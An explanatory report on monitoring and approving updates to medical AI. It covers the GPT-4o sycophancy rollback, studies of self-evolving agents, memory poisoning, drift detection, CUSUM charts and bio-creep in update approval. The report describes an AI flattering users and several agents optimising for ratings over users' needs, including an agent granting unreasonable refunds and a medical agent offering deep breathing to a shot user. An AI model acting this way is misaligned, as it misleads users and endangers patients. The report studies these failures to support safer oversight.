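The best-documented failure of an update to a widely used AI system happened outside medicine. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o counts as a periodically updated model because it was not learning by itself. OpenAI's staff trained the new version and decided to release it.

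OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

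The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for approval can learn to agree too much. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

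OpenAI tested the combined model before release in four ways:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the experts who talked to the model at length said that it "felt" slightly off.

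None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company went ahead with the release because the quantitative results were good, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will look better in a trial that asks whether they are pleased. A medical product could fail in the same way. If a company used patients' ratings both to train a symptom checker and to judge it, the checker could get better ratings by telling worried people that nothing was wrong.

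Users noticed quickly, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the withdrawal to their complaints. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. That night the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

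This was extremely fast by the standards of medical devices, and it was possible only because the fault was visible in ordinary conversation and the old version was still available. A model that missed slightly more tumours would prompt no complaints in its first weekend. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

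### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some agents change through use, and researchers have measured how this affects their safety. They ran the experiments in laboratories, not hospitals, and mostly tested whether an agent still refuses harmful requests.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and save the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout.

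The team also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe responses without the record. With it, top models chose what had earned good ratings over what the user or the business needed in more than 60% of cases. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the records to tempt the agents, so the figure shows that the failure is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a clinic.

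An agent's memory can change its behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues concluded that it had learned to connect refunds with good ratings, and the logs support this explanation. They used only ten test requests at each check, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

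Self-training caused a slower decline. Every tested model that had set itself coding tasks and learned from solving them became less safe. In two models checked every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. The self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful content would not have prevented the decline.

The repairs only partly worked. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

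Later work also suggests that stored experience can make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared seven models with and without it. With stored experience, all seven carried out more harmful requests in a web-browsing test and more physically dangerous ones in a simulated-robot test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether routine memories can have this effect when nobody is attacking the agent. For instance, after weeks of helping developers with configurations, an agent may start treating passwords as ordinary text and stop hiding them.

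*Remembering More, Risking More* also warns that changes in an agent's tasks can be mistaken for effects of its memory. If an email assistant breaks more rules in June than in March, the cause may be its memory or riskier emails in June. To tell which, testers have to give the same tasks to the agent with its March memory and with its June memory. The same applies to a clinical model that learns, because its patients also change over time.

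### Bad data in the learning stream

Bad records can do lasting harm to a model that learns from them. If the Michigan infection model had been retraining itself on its live feed, faulty records from the days the feed failed could have entered its training data.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a mixture of sound and misleading memories. The misleading ones came from deliberate attacks, faulty tool outputs or biased feedback. The agents became substantially less safe, and static warnings in their instructions did not solve the problem. Faulty tool outputs and biased feedback can occur without an attacker, so a hospital can't protect itself with security measures alone.

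*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how poisoned content in an agent's memory can persist, spread and survive attempts to remove it. Suppose a faulty feed causes a hospital's assistant to record wrongly that a patient has no drug allergies, and the assistant uses this in a summary that it also stores. Deleting the original entry would leave the error in the summary. Going back to an earlier version of the model wouldn't help either, since the error is in the memory. The hospital could restore last month's memory, but it would then lose every correct entry made since.

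A maker of such a system would therefore have to record where each memory came from and what the system later derived from it. The survey lists the lack of such records, and of tests to confirm that deleted content is gone, among the field's main gaps. Stricter control of memory also has drawbacks. In one evaluation the survey describes, a rule limiting what an agent could recall reduced leaks of private information but also held back information the agent was allowed to share.

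### The comparison nobody has made

The evidence gives some support to all three views of regulation. Freezing looks reasonable for a tool that only ranks patients in a fairly stable setting, if somebody checks it. It looks much worse for a tool whose probabilities feed directly into decisions, as the bed forecast in Perth shows. The evidence most strongly supports approval of planned changes. Recalibration often restores most of the lost performance, and because it changes only one or two numbers, a maker can describe and test it before the product goes on sale.

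The evidence for letting models update themselves is weak. In Perth, weekly retraining was barely better than monthly, and with monthly retraining a company can easily have a person approve all twelve versions a year. The case for continuous evaluation is much stronger, since ChatGPT went wrong within days and the customer-service agent within a few dozen tasks.

Nearly all the clinical comparisons replayed old records, so the choice of version affected nobody's treatment. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to start with the same model at many hospitals and randomly assign each hospital to one of four arrangements: a locked version, monthly recalibration, monthly retraining with human approval, or automatic updating within limits. All four groups would need the same monitoring. The researchers would compare calibration, missed cases and patient outcomes, analyze small patient groups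 separately, and test every version on a fixed set of old and rare cases to detect forgetting.

Such a trial would need about 1,100 patients with the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%. The Michigan hospital had 188 infections in a year, so it would take almost six years to supply enough patients for one group. Twenty-four hospitals of that size, six to a group, could supply enough for all four groups in about a year, or somewhat longer because patients at the same hospital resemble one another. The trial would also have to run until something important changed, such as a treatment, a test or the mix of patients, because without such a change all four versions might do equally well.

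## Whether monitoring can detect harm when a system changes its own data

Every hospital in such a trial would need monitoring that can distinguish a failing model from a working one. This is fairly easy when nobody acts on the predictions, as in the Perth simulation and Michigan's shadow year. It becomes much harder once doctors treat the patients a model flags, because the treatment changes the outcomes used to judge the model.

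### Four ways to watch a model

The quickest method is to track the inputs. One common measure is the population stability index. Staff divide patients into groups and compare each group's present share (*a*) with its share when the model was tested (*e*), then add up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all the groups. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the index passes 0.1 and retraining the model when it passes 0.2. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 72%, the index is about 0.21, which is above the retraining threshold. But the model may still be as accurate as before for both age groups. The index would also miss pure concept drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* notes that most research on detecting shifts does not assess whether they affect performance.

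Comparing predictions with outcome labels measures performance directly, but the labels can be slow or unreliable. *Validation is not enough* gives the typical waits for the Epic Sepsis Model's labels. A sepsis label takes days to weeks because someone has to code or review the patient's record. Transfer to intensive care, used as a label, is known within hours or days, but it depends on hospital policy. If a hospital runs short of intensive care beds, it will transfer fewer patients, and the model will seem to give more false alarms.

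Some newer tools estimate performance without labels. The simplest approach uses the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 92% confident on average about 1,000 scans, about 920 of its answers should be right. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, which calibrates confidence separately for each class, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", so that its estimates depend less on how common each class is. MOVAL's estimates of accuracy had 36.4% less error than those of existing methods. MOVAL was designed mainly for changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner, and the paper presents it as an aid that cannot by itself guarantee safe deployment.

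*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which relies on disagreement between models. If several models that fit the old data equally well begin to give different answers for new patients, some of them must be wrong, and the deployed model may be among them. D3M is mathematically guaranteed to detect harmful shifts, provided that the data change in certain ways.

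No method of this kind can detect pure concept drift. These methods use only the inputs and the models' outputs, so their accuracy estimates would stay the same.

Experts can also review a sample of cases. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, although a small one misses rare errors. Hospitals often have only a sample that the software itself helped to select. Suppose 50 women have breast cancer and the software flags 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags but only a tenth of the others, so they find all 40 flagged cancers but only one of the other ten, and the sensitivity appears to be 98%. If a fault then cut the number of flagged cancers to 25, the apparent sensitivity would still be about 91%, although the true figure would be 50%. Statisticians call this verification bias. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients corrects it, but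 for cancer this may mean extra scans or a long wait.

### The cumulative sum chart

When labels are available, someone has to decide whether a bad week is a sign of trouble or just chance. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up small excesses over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*

Here *t* is the week number and *x*ₜ is the number of errors found that week. The expected weekly number of errors when the model is working normally is *m*. The allowance *k* keeps small excesses from counting, and *h* is the alarm limit. The running total of excess errors, *S*ₜ, starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of low error counts can't offset a later rise.

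Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of cases and the hospital checks 200 labelled cases a week. Then *m* is 10, and the standard deviation of the weekly count is about 3.1. A common choice is to set *k* at half a standard deviation and *h* at five standard deviations, so *k* is about 1.5 errors and *h* is about 15. In two normal weeks with 9 and 12 errors, the total goes to 0 and then 0.5. The error rate then doubles to 10%, and the next three weeks bring 19, 17 and 22 errors. The total rises to 8, then 13.5, then 24, and the alarm goes off in the third week after the change.

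The chart is much less effective for a subgroup with 20 cases a week, because the expected number of errors rises only from one to two, a difference that chance often produces. The table gives approximate averages for both situations, with *k* set to 0.5 for the subgroup.

| Labelled cases a week | Alarm limit *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay after errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 10 years | 2–3 weeks |
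| 20 | 4.9 | 6 years | 9–10 weeks |
| 20 | 2.5 | 14 months | 5–6 weeks |

Lowering the limit for the subgroup speeds up detection by about four weeks but makes false alarms more than five times as frequent. A hospital that watched 20 such subgroups with the lower limit would have to investigate a false alarm roughly every three weeks. If the hospital watched only the total and the error rate doubled in this subgroup alone, the total would rise from 10 errors a week to 11. That increase is less than the allowance, so the main chart would probably take more than a year to give an alarm. All these delays are counted from when the labels arrive, so a 90-day outcome like that of the veterans' score would add about 13 weeks to each.

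The CUSUM chart detects changes sooner than most alternatives. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, it detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 samples on average, compared with 44 for a chart that judges each sample alone. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, compared four charts with similar false alarm rates. When the frequency of an event rose from 1% to 3% of patients, CUSUM detected the change after 320 patients and the simplest chart after 600. They also cite a review of 1,488 charts used by English hospital boards, only 6% of which included limits showing how much variation to expect from chance.

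The textbook chapter recommends starting the running total at half the alarm limit when a factory restarts a machine after a repair, in case the repair failed. This cuts the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent. A hospital could do the same whenever it installs a new version of a model.

### When success looks like failure

All these calculations assume that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, each with a predicted 40% risk of deterioration, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The hospital's records then show that 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated. The model hasn't changed and was right about each patient's risk without treatment, but it appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of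 two. A chart tracking its calibration would raise an alarm because the treatment worked.

A hospital can't tell from these records alone whether the model is good. The records would look the same if the patients' true risk had been 20% and the treatment useless. The hospital should keep using a good model, but in this other case it is giving 100 patients a useless treatment because the model exaggerated their risk. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which case is true.

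Retraining on these records can harm patients. The new version estimates a 20% risk for patients with these characteristics. If the hospital treats only patients above 30%, it stops treating them, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate instead of 20. At the next retraining, the model estimates a 40% risk from the untreated patients' records and flags such patients again. The model could alternate like this indefinitely, harming patients in every other round. Adding treatment to the inputs would help only if some similar patients had gone untreated, and the records contain no such patients if doctors always follow the model.

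A model's predictions can also affect the labels it later trains on. A doctor who trusts the model may record sepsis partly because the model flagged it, so a false alarm can enter the training data as a true case. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites research in which heavy reliance on a model led to more false positives when the model later trained on cases it had made predictions for.

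### Monitoring the untreated patients

One remedy is to judge the model only on patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works, and calls the problem of treatment altering outcomes "confounding medical interventions". Patients who receive only standard care mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks among them changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. An average such as overall accuracy can therefore change in this group even if the model is as good as before.

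Their solution is to monitor how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk, instead of averaging over all untreated patients. They prove that this gives valid results under either of two assumptions.

One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk must have the same chance of deteriorating without treatment. This fails if doctors notice something the model doesn't capture, such as a patient looking grey, and treat those patients first. Grouping patients by other recorded factors that influence treatment, as well as by predicted risk, can relax the assumption.

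Under the other assumption, time-constant selection bias, doctors can use such hidden information as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose patients with a given prediction have a true untreated risk of 40%, but doctors treat the sickest, so only 30% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the observed rate later rises to 45% and the gap is still ten percentage points, the true risk has risen to 55%. The chart can therefore detect the 15-point rise even though it can't show the true risk itself.

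The procedure is a version of the CUSUM chart:

1. The team collects outcomes from an initial group of untreated patients and estimates how outcomes relate to predicted risk.
2. For each later untreated patient, the software subtracts the expected risk from the actual outcome (1 or 0) and weights the difference by the patient's predicted risk and any other factors in the analysis.
3. It adds up these weighted differences from every possible starting date to the present and keeps the largest total, since nobody knows when a change might have begun.
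4. It simulates many series of outcomes in which nothing changes, and sets the alarm limit so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, would ever cross it.

The method also works for models that keep retraining, but the outcomes used for retraining must stay separate from those used for monitoring. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when the initial group was small and approached the intended 10% as the group grew. The rate was also close to 10% for a retrained logistic regression model in an unchanging population, but it was 19% for a more complex type of model because that model didn't stay calibrated after each update.

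Retraining made real changes harder to detect. After a large shift, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller shift, the chart gave an alarm less than half the time, because retraining had often corrected the model first. In those cases, the missed alarm is harmless only for patients who arrive after the correction.

Doctors' trust in the model affected detection most when the danger was concentrated among high-risk patients. If doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, few of these patients remained in the untreated group, and the chart took much longer to detect a change in their risk. Detection also depended on the method's assumptions. When doctors began to rely more on hidden information just as the model declined, the chance of detection fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the decline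 began. But a new disease could plausibly change both patients' risks and doctors' treatment choices within the same week.

They also tried the method on a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the calculator on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 and then locked it. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm set at 20%. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and gave an alarm about half a year later, late in 2020.

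The team lists several possible causes, including different surgical patients during the pandemic and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. If the drug change altered which patients went untreated, the alarm might reflect the selection of patients rather than a decline in the model. Because nobody had used the calculator to make decisions, the example tests how the method performs with ordinary treatment, not with treatment prompted by the model.

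In a second run, the team retrained the calculator after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The chart gave no alarm, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.63. This is encouraging but weak evidence for retraining, because monitoring began in October 2020, months after the apparent shift, and an AUROC of 0.63 is poor.

### Choosing what to monitor

A hospital also has to decide which kind of decline in a model's performance to monitor for. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several options for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor can book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one.

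A model could be held to one of three standards. The loosest requires that its positive and negative predictions be right often enough on average. A stricter one requires this in each of several named subgroups. The strictest requires that predicted risks not be too extreme for any kind of patient. A hospital could check any of these with ordinary records, or it could randomise which patients get an appointment.

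To correct for treatment, the first two standards give more weight to patients who received an unusual decision. If a patient had a 10% chance of going without an appointment and did go without one, that patient counts ten times. The correction fails when some patients have no chance of one of the options. Feng and colleagues point out that this is more likely when the model is accurate, because doctors follow it more closely. The third standard does not need these weights. With ordinary records, however, all three methods assume that doctors have no relevant information beyond what the records contain.

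The team simulated 12 kinds of sudden decline in the model's performance, varying the size of the decline, which patients it affected and whether they had an appointment. A naive chart that ignored treatment performed inconsistently. It detected the decline fastest when everyone was affected, partly because appointments had already made the model look worse before the decline began, but in other cases it was among the slowest. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the strictest standard detected decline most reliably.

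Randomisation sped up detection when the decline affected patients with appointments, who were fewer in the ordinary records, and slowed it down when the decline affected patients without appointments. Feng and colleagues conclude that using the strictest standard with ordinary records would be reasonable here. However, they designed the simulation so that the assumption about doctors' information held, and a real hospital can't verify that assumption. The strictest standard can also raise an alarm about a tiny subgroup for which the model was never well calibrated.

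### Random holdouts

A good model paired with an effective treatment can produce the same records as a bad model paired with a useless treatment, so some researchers propose deliberate experiments. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, which are groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes can provide unbiased data for testing and retraining the model.

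Hold-out sets can harm the patients in them. If a hospital flags 100 patients a week, as in the example above, and withholds treatment from ten of them at random, four of the ten will deteriorate instead of two, which adds up to about 100 preventable deteriorations a year. The hospital would, however, notice within about seven weeks if the true risk of flagged patients fell from 40% to 20%. An ethics committee could hardly accept this once the treatment was known to work, but it might while the benefit was uncertain, or for patients just above the cut-off. Hospitals could also withhold only the prediction and let doctors treat as they see fit. This is safer, but some of the patients would receive treatment anyway.

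Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest running an experiment before training a model. Researchers randomly assign people one of two predictions and check whether outcomes differ between the groups. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other have the outcome, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a minimum of about 41 people per group. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the study would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would require about 82 people per group. If the rates were 40% and 38%, even the minimum would be about 4,600 per group.

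The experiment tests whether predictions affect outcomes. If they do, a developer has reason not to trust ordinary monitoring or retraining. However, the experiment assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, and giving doctors random warnings about real patients would rarely be ethical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* also mentions CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method designed to identify whether the model or something external caused a drift. That is probably the most useful distinction for a team deciding whether to retrain, because retraining suits an external change but can make a feedback loop worse.

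### Logs and incident reports

Companies and regulators also collect data for purposes other than measuring performance. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using such data to compare systems. Their main example is California's disengagement reports, which record when a self-driving car under test hands control to a human or the human takes over. A company may report few disengagements because it tests on quiet, easy roads.

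Data on medical AI tools can fail to support a claim about safety in several ways. Suppose one sepsis tool has caused 12 incident reports and another only three. If 200 hospitals use the first and 20 use the second, the first has the lower rate per hospital. The second tool's hospitals may also have sicker patients or stricter reporting rules. Incident reports are also an incomplete measure of safety because they count only the failures that somebody noticed and attributed to the tool.

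Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", written before deployment. The evaluator first states the claim, then specifies which outcome would support it, how many opportunities for failure to count, which settings it covers, how events get into the data and who can check the analysis. For a system that changes, the contract should also require every log entry to identify the version in use. Otherwise nobody can calculate an error rate for each version.

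The company that runs a system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't think this rules out company studies. They cite one that compared crashes during 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with benchmarks for human drivers, a comparison outsiders could not have made from public crash reports alone. They recommend open methods and, where possible, independent replication. Nobody has yet tested the contract they propose, but the basic advice takes little effort to follow, and a company can't later recover information it never recorded.

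### What users' approval leaves out

Ratings and complaints are among the easiest data to collect about a deployed system. They arrive within hours and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as they did when an update made ChatGPT flatter users. But the people who respond are few and unrepresentative. If doctors rate 300 of 10,000 summaries and approve of 90% of those 300, the hospital cannot infer from this how good the other 9,700 are. Busy doctors may rate only the summaries that annoyed them, and those who disliked the tool most may have stopped using it.

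A bigger problem is that users' approval depends on what they can see. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries of patients' notes a week, 50 of them with a serious error. Doctors notice one error in five, so the hospital receives ten complaints. An update then doubles the errors to 100, but the new summaries read so smoothly that doctors notice only one in ten. The hospital still receives ten complaints a week, and doctors' ratings of the tool may even improve.

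Patients can report the kinds of harm that Andrea Downing described to the FDA, such as extra visits. But they usually cannot judge whether a diagnosis was right, and they may not know that software was involved.

Staff also give feedback through their actions. *Validation is not enough* lists how often staff acknowledge alerts and how quickly they act on them among the signals that need no labels. A sudden drop in acknowledgements should be investigated, but the cause may be less accurate alerts, a shortage of staff or fatigue with alerts. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may have stopped questioning the tool. User feedback is therefore useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are. It would be more useful if the hospital asked users for their opinion on a random sample of outputs and had an expert check the same outputs against the original notes.

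### Where detection is reliable

Monitoring is most reliable for a system like the Perth bed forecast, whose outcomes arrive quickly. Opening an extra bed probably has little effect on how many children need one, so a plain CUSUM chart would work well even if managers acted on the forecast.

Software that reads mammograms is harder to monitor, but the difficulty is manageable. Its output can affect whether anyone looks for cancer, but not whether a woman already has it. Random checks of unflagged women correct for verification bias, although the results may take a year or more.

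Sepsis alerts and similar warnings are the hardest case, because they are meant to change the outcome they predict. A hospital can monitor the untreated patients if it makes one of the assumptions Feng and colleagues describe, or it can randomly withhold some alerts. If it does neither, it can still detect broken data feeds and sudden changes in the number of alerts, but it can't reliably tell whether the predictions are still right.

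Shadow deployment doesn't fully solve this problem for updates. While a hospital runs a new version in the background, doctors are still acting on the old version's alerts. The new version can correctly flag a patient as high-risk and still appear wrong because the old version's alert led to treatment that prevented the predicted harm. Michigan's shadow year avoided this because clinicians couldn't see any version of the model.

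A model that updated itself weekly would go through about ten versions before a chart detected a doubling of errors in the subgroup with 20 cases a week. The alarm would mean that something was wrong with the updating process, but it wouldn't show which version the hospital should return to.

### Whether alarms prevent harm

A correct alarm helps patients only if someone finds the cause and fixes it in time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is limited. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* adds that researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action. The best evidence on control charts comes from surgery, where two large randomised trials reached different results.

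*Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2021) tested charts at 29 US community hospitals over 237,704 operations. Groups of operations began with traditional surveillance alone, and charts were added at randomly chosen times. The charts led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 under traditional surveillance alone. Infections did not fall, with a rate of 0.87 per 100 operations with charts and 0.79 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alarms seem to have pointed to real problems, since 90% of the infections that investigators analysed after them involved at least two lapses in good practice, but telling hospitals about the lapses was apparently not enough to reduce infections.

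A French trial, *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020), had a better result. It studied 155,362 adults in 40 surgical departments. Surgical teams that used charts and received regular feedback on their results had fewer major adverse events, and reoperations fell by about 16% relative to the other departments. The French trial may have done better because the feedback went to the surgical teams, who could change their own practice, but this is only a guess because the two trials also measured different outcomes. Neither trial involved AI, which may be easier to fix than surgical habits because a hospital can switch off a faulty model in minutes.

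To find out whether monitoring AI prevents harm, researchers could randomise when each hospital starts to monitor a model it already uses. Every hospital would store the same data from the beginning, but staff would see the monitoring charts only after their start date, and they would have a written plan for responding to each type of alarm. An independent committee would need access to the data throughout so it could step in if it saw serious harm. The main outcome should be harm to patients, such as missed cases that led to death or disability, and the people judging it shouldn't know whether the charts were in use.

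A trial comparing hospitals with and without monitoring would have to be large, because most models don't fail badly in a given year. If one in ten did, a trial with 100 hospitals in each group would include about ten failures per group. That might be enough to show that monitoring greatly shortens failures, but probably not that it reduces deaths. Researchers could learn about detection faster by planting faults. They would secretly swap in a damaged version of a model during a shadow run, then measure how long the monitoring team took to notice it, find the cause and restore the old version. No patient would be at risk, and the researchers would know exactly when each failure began.

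## Whether a long series of updates can be approved without gradual decline

Monitoring can reveal that the version in use has got worse. A product whose maker releases a new version every month can also decline over many releases, even if every version passes its test.

Suppose a cancer detector has a sensitivity of 90%, and its maker may release any version whose sensitivity is at most one percentage point below the current version's. Ten updates that each lose one point would all be within this non-inferiority margin, but together they would lower sensitivity to 80% and double the number of missed cancers. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before it.

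A proper statistical test makes that exact sequence unlikely, because a version passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. A version that was truly one point worse would pass about 5% of the time. But if the test were large, a version that was half a point worse would pass quite often, and twenty such updates would also add up to a loss of ten points.

Harmful updates can also pass by chance. If a maker proposes 20 harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is a worst case, since few makers would propose 20 harmful updates in a row. A stricter test only delays the problem. If each harmful update has a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes reaches 63% after 200 harmful proposals.

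### Approval as a series of tests

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA had just proposed that makers follow an "algorithm change protocol" agreed in advance, but had not said what statistical rule it should contain. They considered a fully automatic protocol in which the maker proposes a new version at regular intervals and software decides whether to approve it, using labelled data collected after the proposal. The maker may propose anything, including worse versions.

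Statisticians call this online hypothesis testing, because the hypotheses arrive one after another and nobody knows how many will follow. The protocol tests the hypothesis that the new version is unacceptable and approves the version only if the data reject that hypothesis. An acceptable version must improve either sensitivity or specificity without worsening the other by more than the margin.

Feng and colleagues define two ways to measure a protocol's mistakes. One, the Bad Approval Count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest.

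The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios suit a maker that can tolerate occasional setbacks as long as the product improves overall. An approved version becomes a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of benchmarks. The other divides the number of benchmarks that were not really superior by the same total. Both divide by benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could collect any number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equivalent versions.

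To keep these measures within a limit, the protocol allocates part of its permitted error to each new test and recovers that part when the test drops out of the window. If it is controlling the ratios, it also gains more permitted error whenever it finds a new benchmark.

The team compared six policies in simulations, with a margin of five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update, so any two consecutive updates together made both measures worse. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

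| Policy | Steadily declining proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Control the Bad Approval Count | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Control the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Testing each update only against the latest version led to bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. Over 200 rounds, this policy approved about nine updates, which together lowered sensitivity by more than seven points and specificity by nearly as much. The two policies with error control each approved only about one update.

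### The original, the latest and the best

Testing only against the original version worked well when every proposed update lowered performance, but badly when the product had already improved. Suppose the original finds 70% of cancers and the current version finds 80%. A new version that finds 72% passes easily, although it would miss eight more cancers in every 100 than the current version. In the simulation where the performance of proposed updates rose and fell, this policy approved about 42 updates, including declines as well as improvements.

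Comparing each new version with both the original and the latest, as the FDA asks, protects the original level of performance but not later improvements. If updates raise sensitivity from 70% to 80%, later updates can lower it again by half a point at a time and still pass, because each version is close to its predecessor and better than the original. Feng and colleagues prevent this by comparing each candidate with every previously approved version. A maker could get most of the same protection by also comparing each candidate with the best version so far.

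A policy that limits bad approvals also delays good updates. In a simulation where the maker kept retraining on a growing set of data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, compared with 57% for the original version. Averaged over the whole period, however, sensitivity was 92% if the maker released every update and 82.5% under the policy that limited bad approvals. Patients treated early in the period would have been better off if every update had been released, although nobody could have known that in advance.

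The error control also covers only a limited window, so bad approvals can accumulate over time. Feng and colleagues allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds. For a product updated monthly, that permits about 1.6 bad approvals in ten years. An unlimited window would prevent this, but the protocol would use up its error allowance, never regain it, and soon approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and let the automatic protocol handle updates in between. The protocol also cannot return to an earlier version, because it can only keep the current one or move to a newer one.

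The policies that control errors were designed for a population that stays the same. In simulations, they still worked when the patients changed, as long as the versions' ranking from best to worst stayed the same. They performed poorly when the ranking changed over time, because a bad version could look better for a while.

### When the patients change too

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for changing populations called learning to approve. The software runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves each new version immediately, another requires a statistical test, and another never uses any version. After each batch of patients with known outcomes, the software gives less weight to strategies that have done badly. The deployed system averages the predictions of the approved versions,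 or sometimes abstains and leaves the patient to a doctor.

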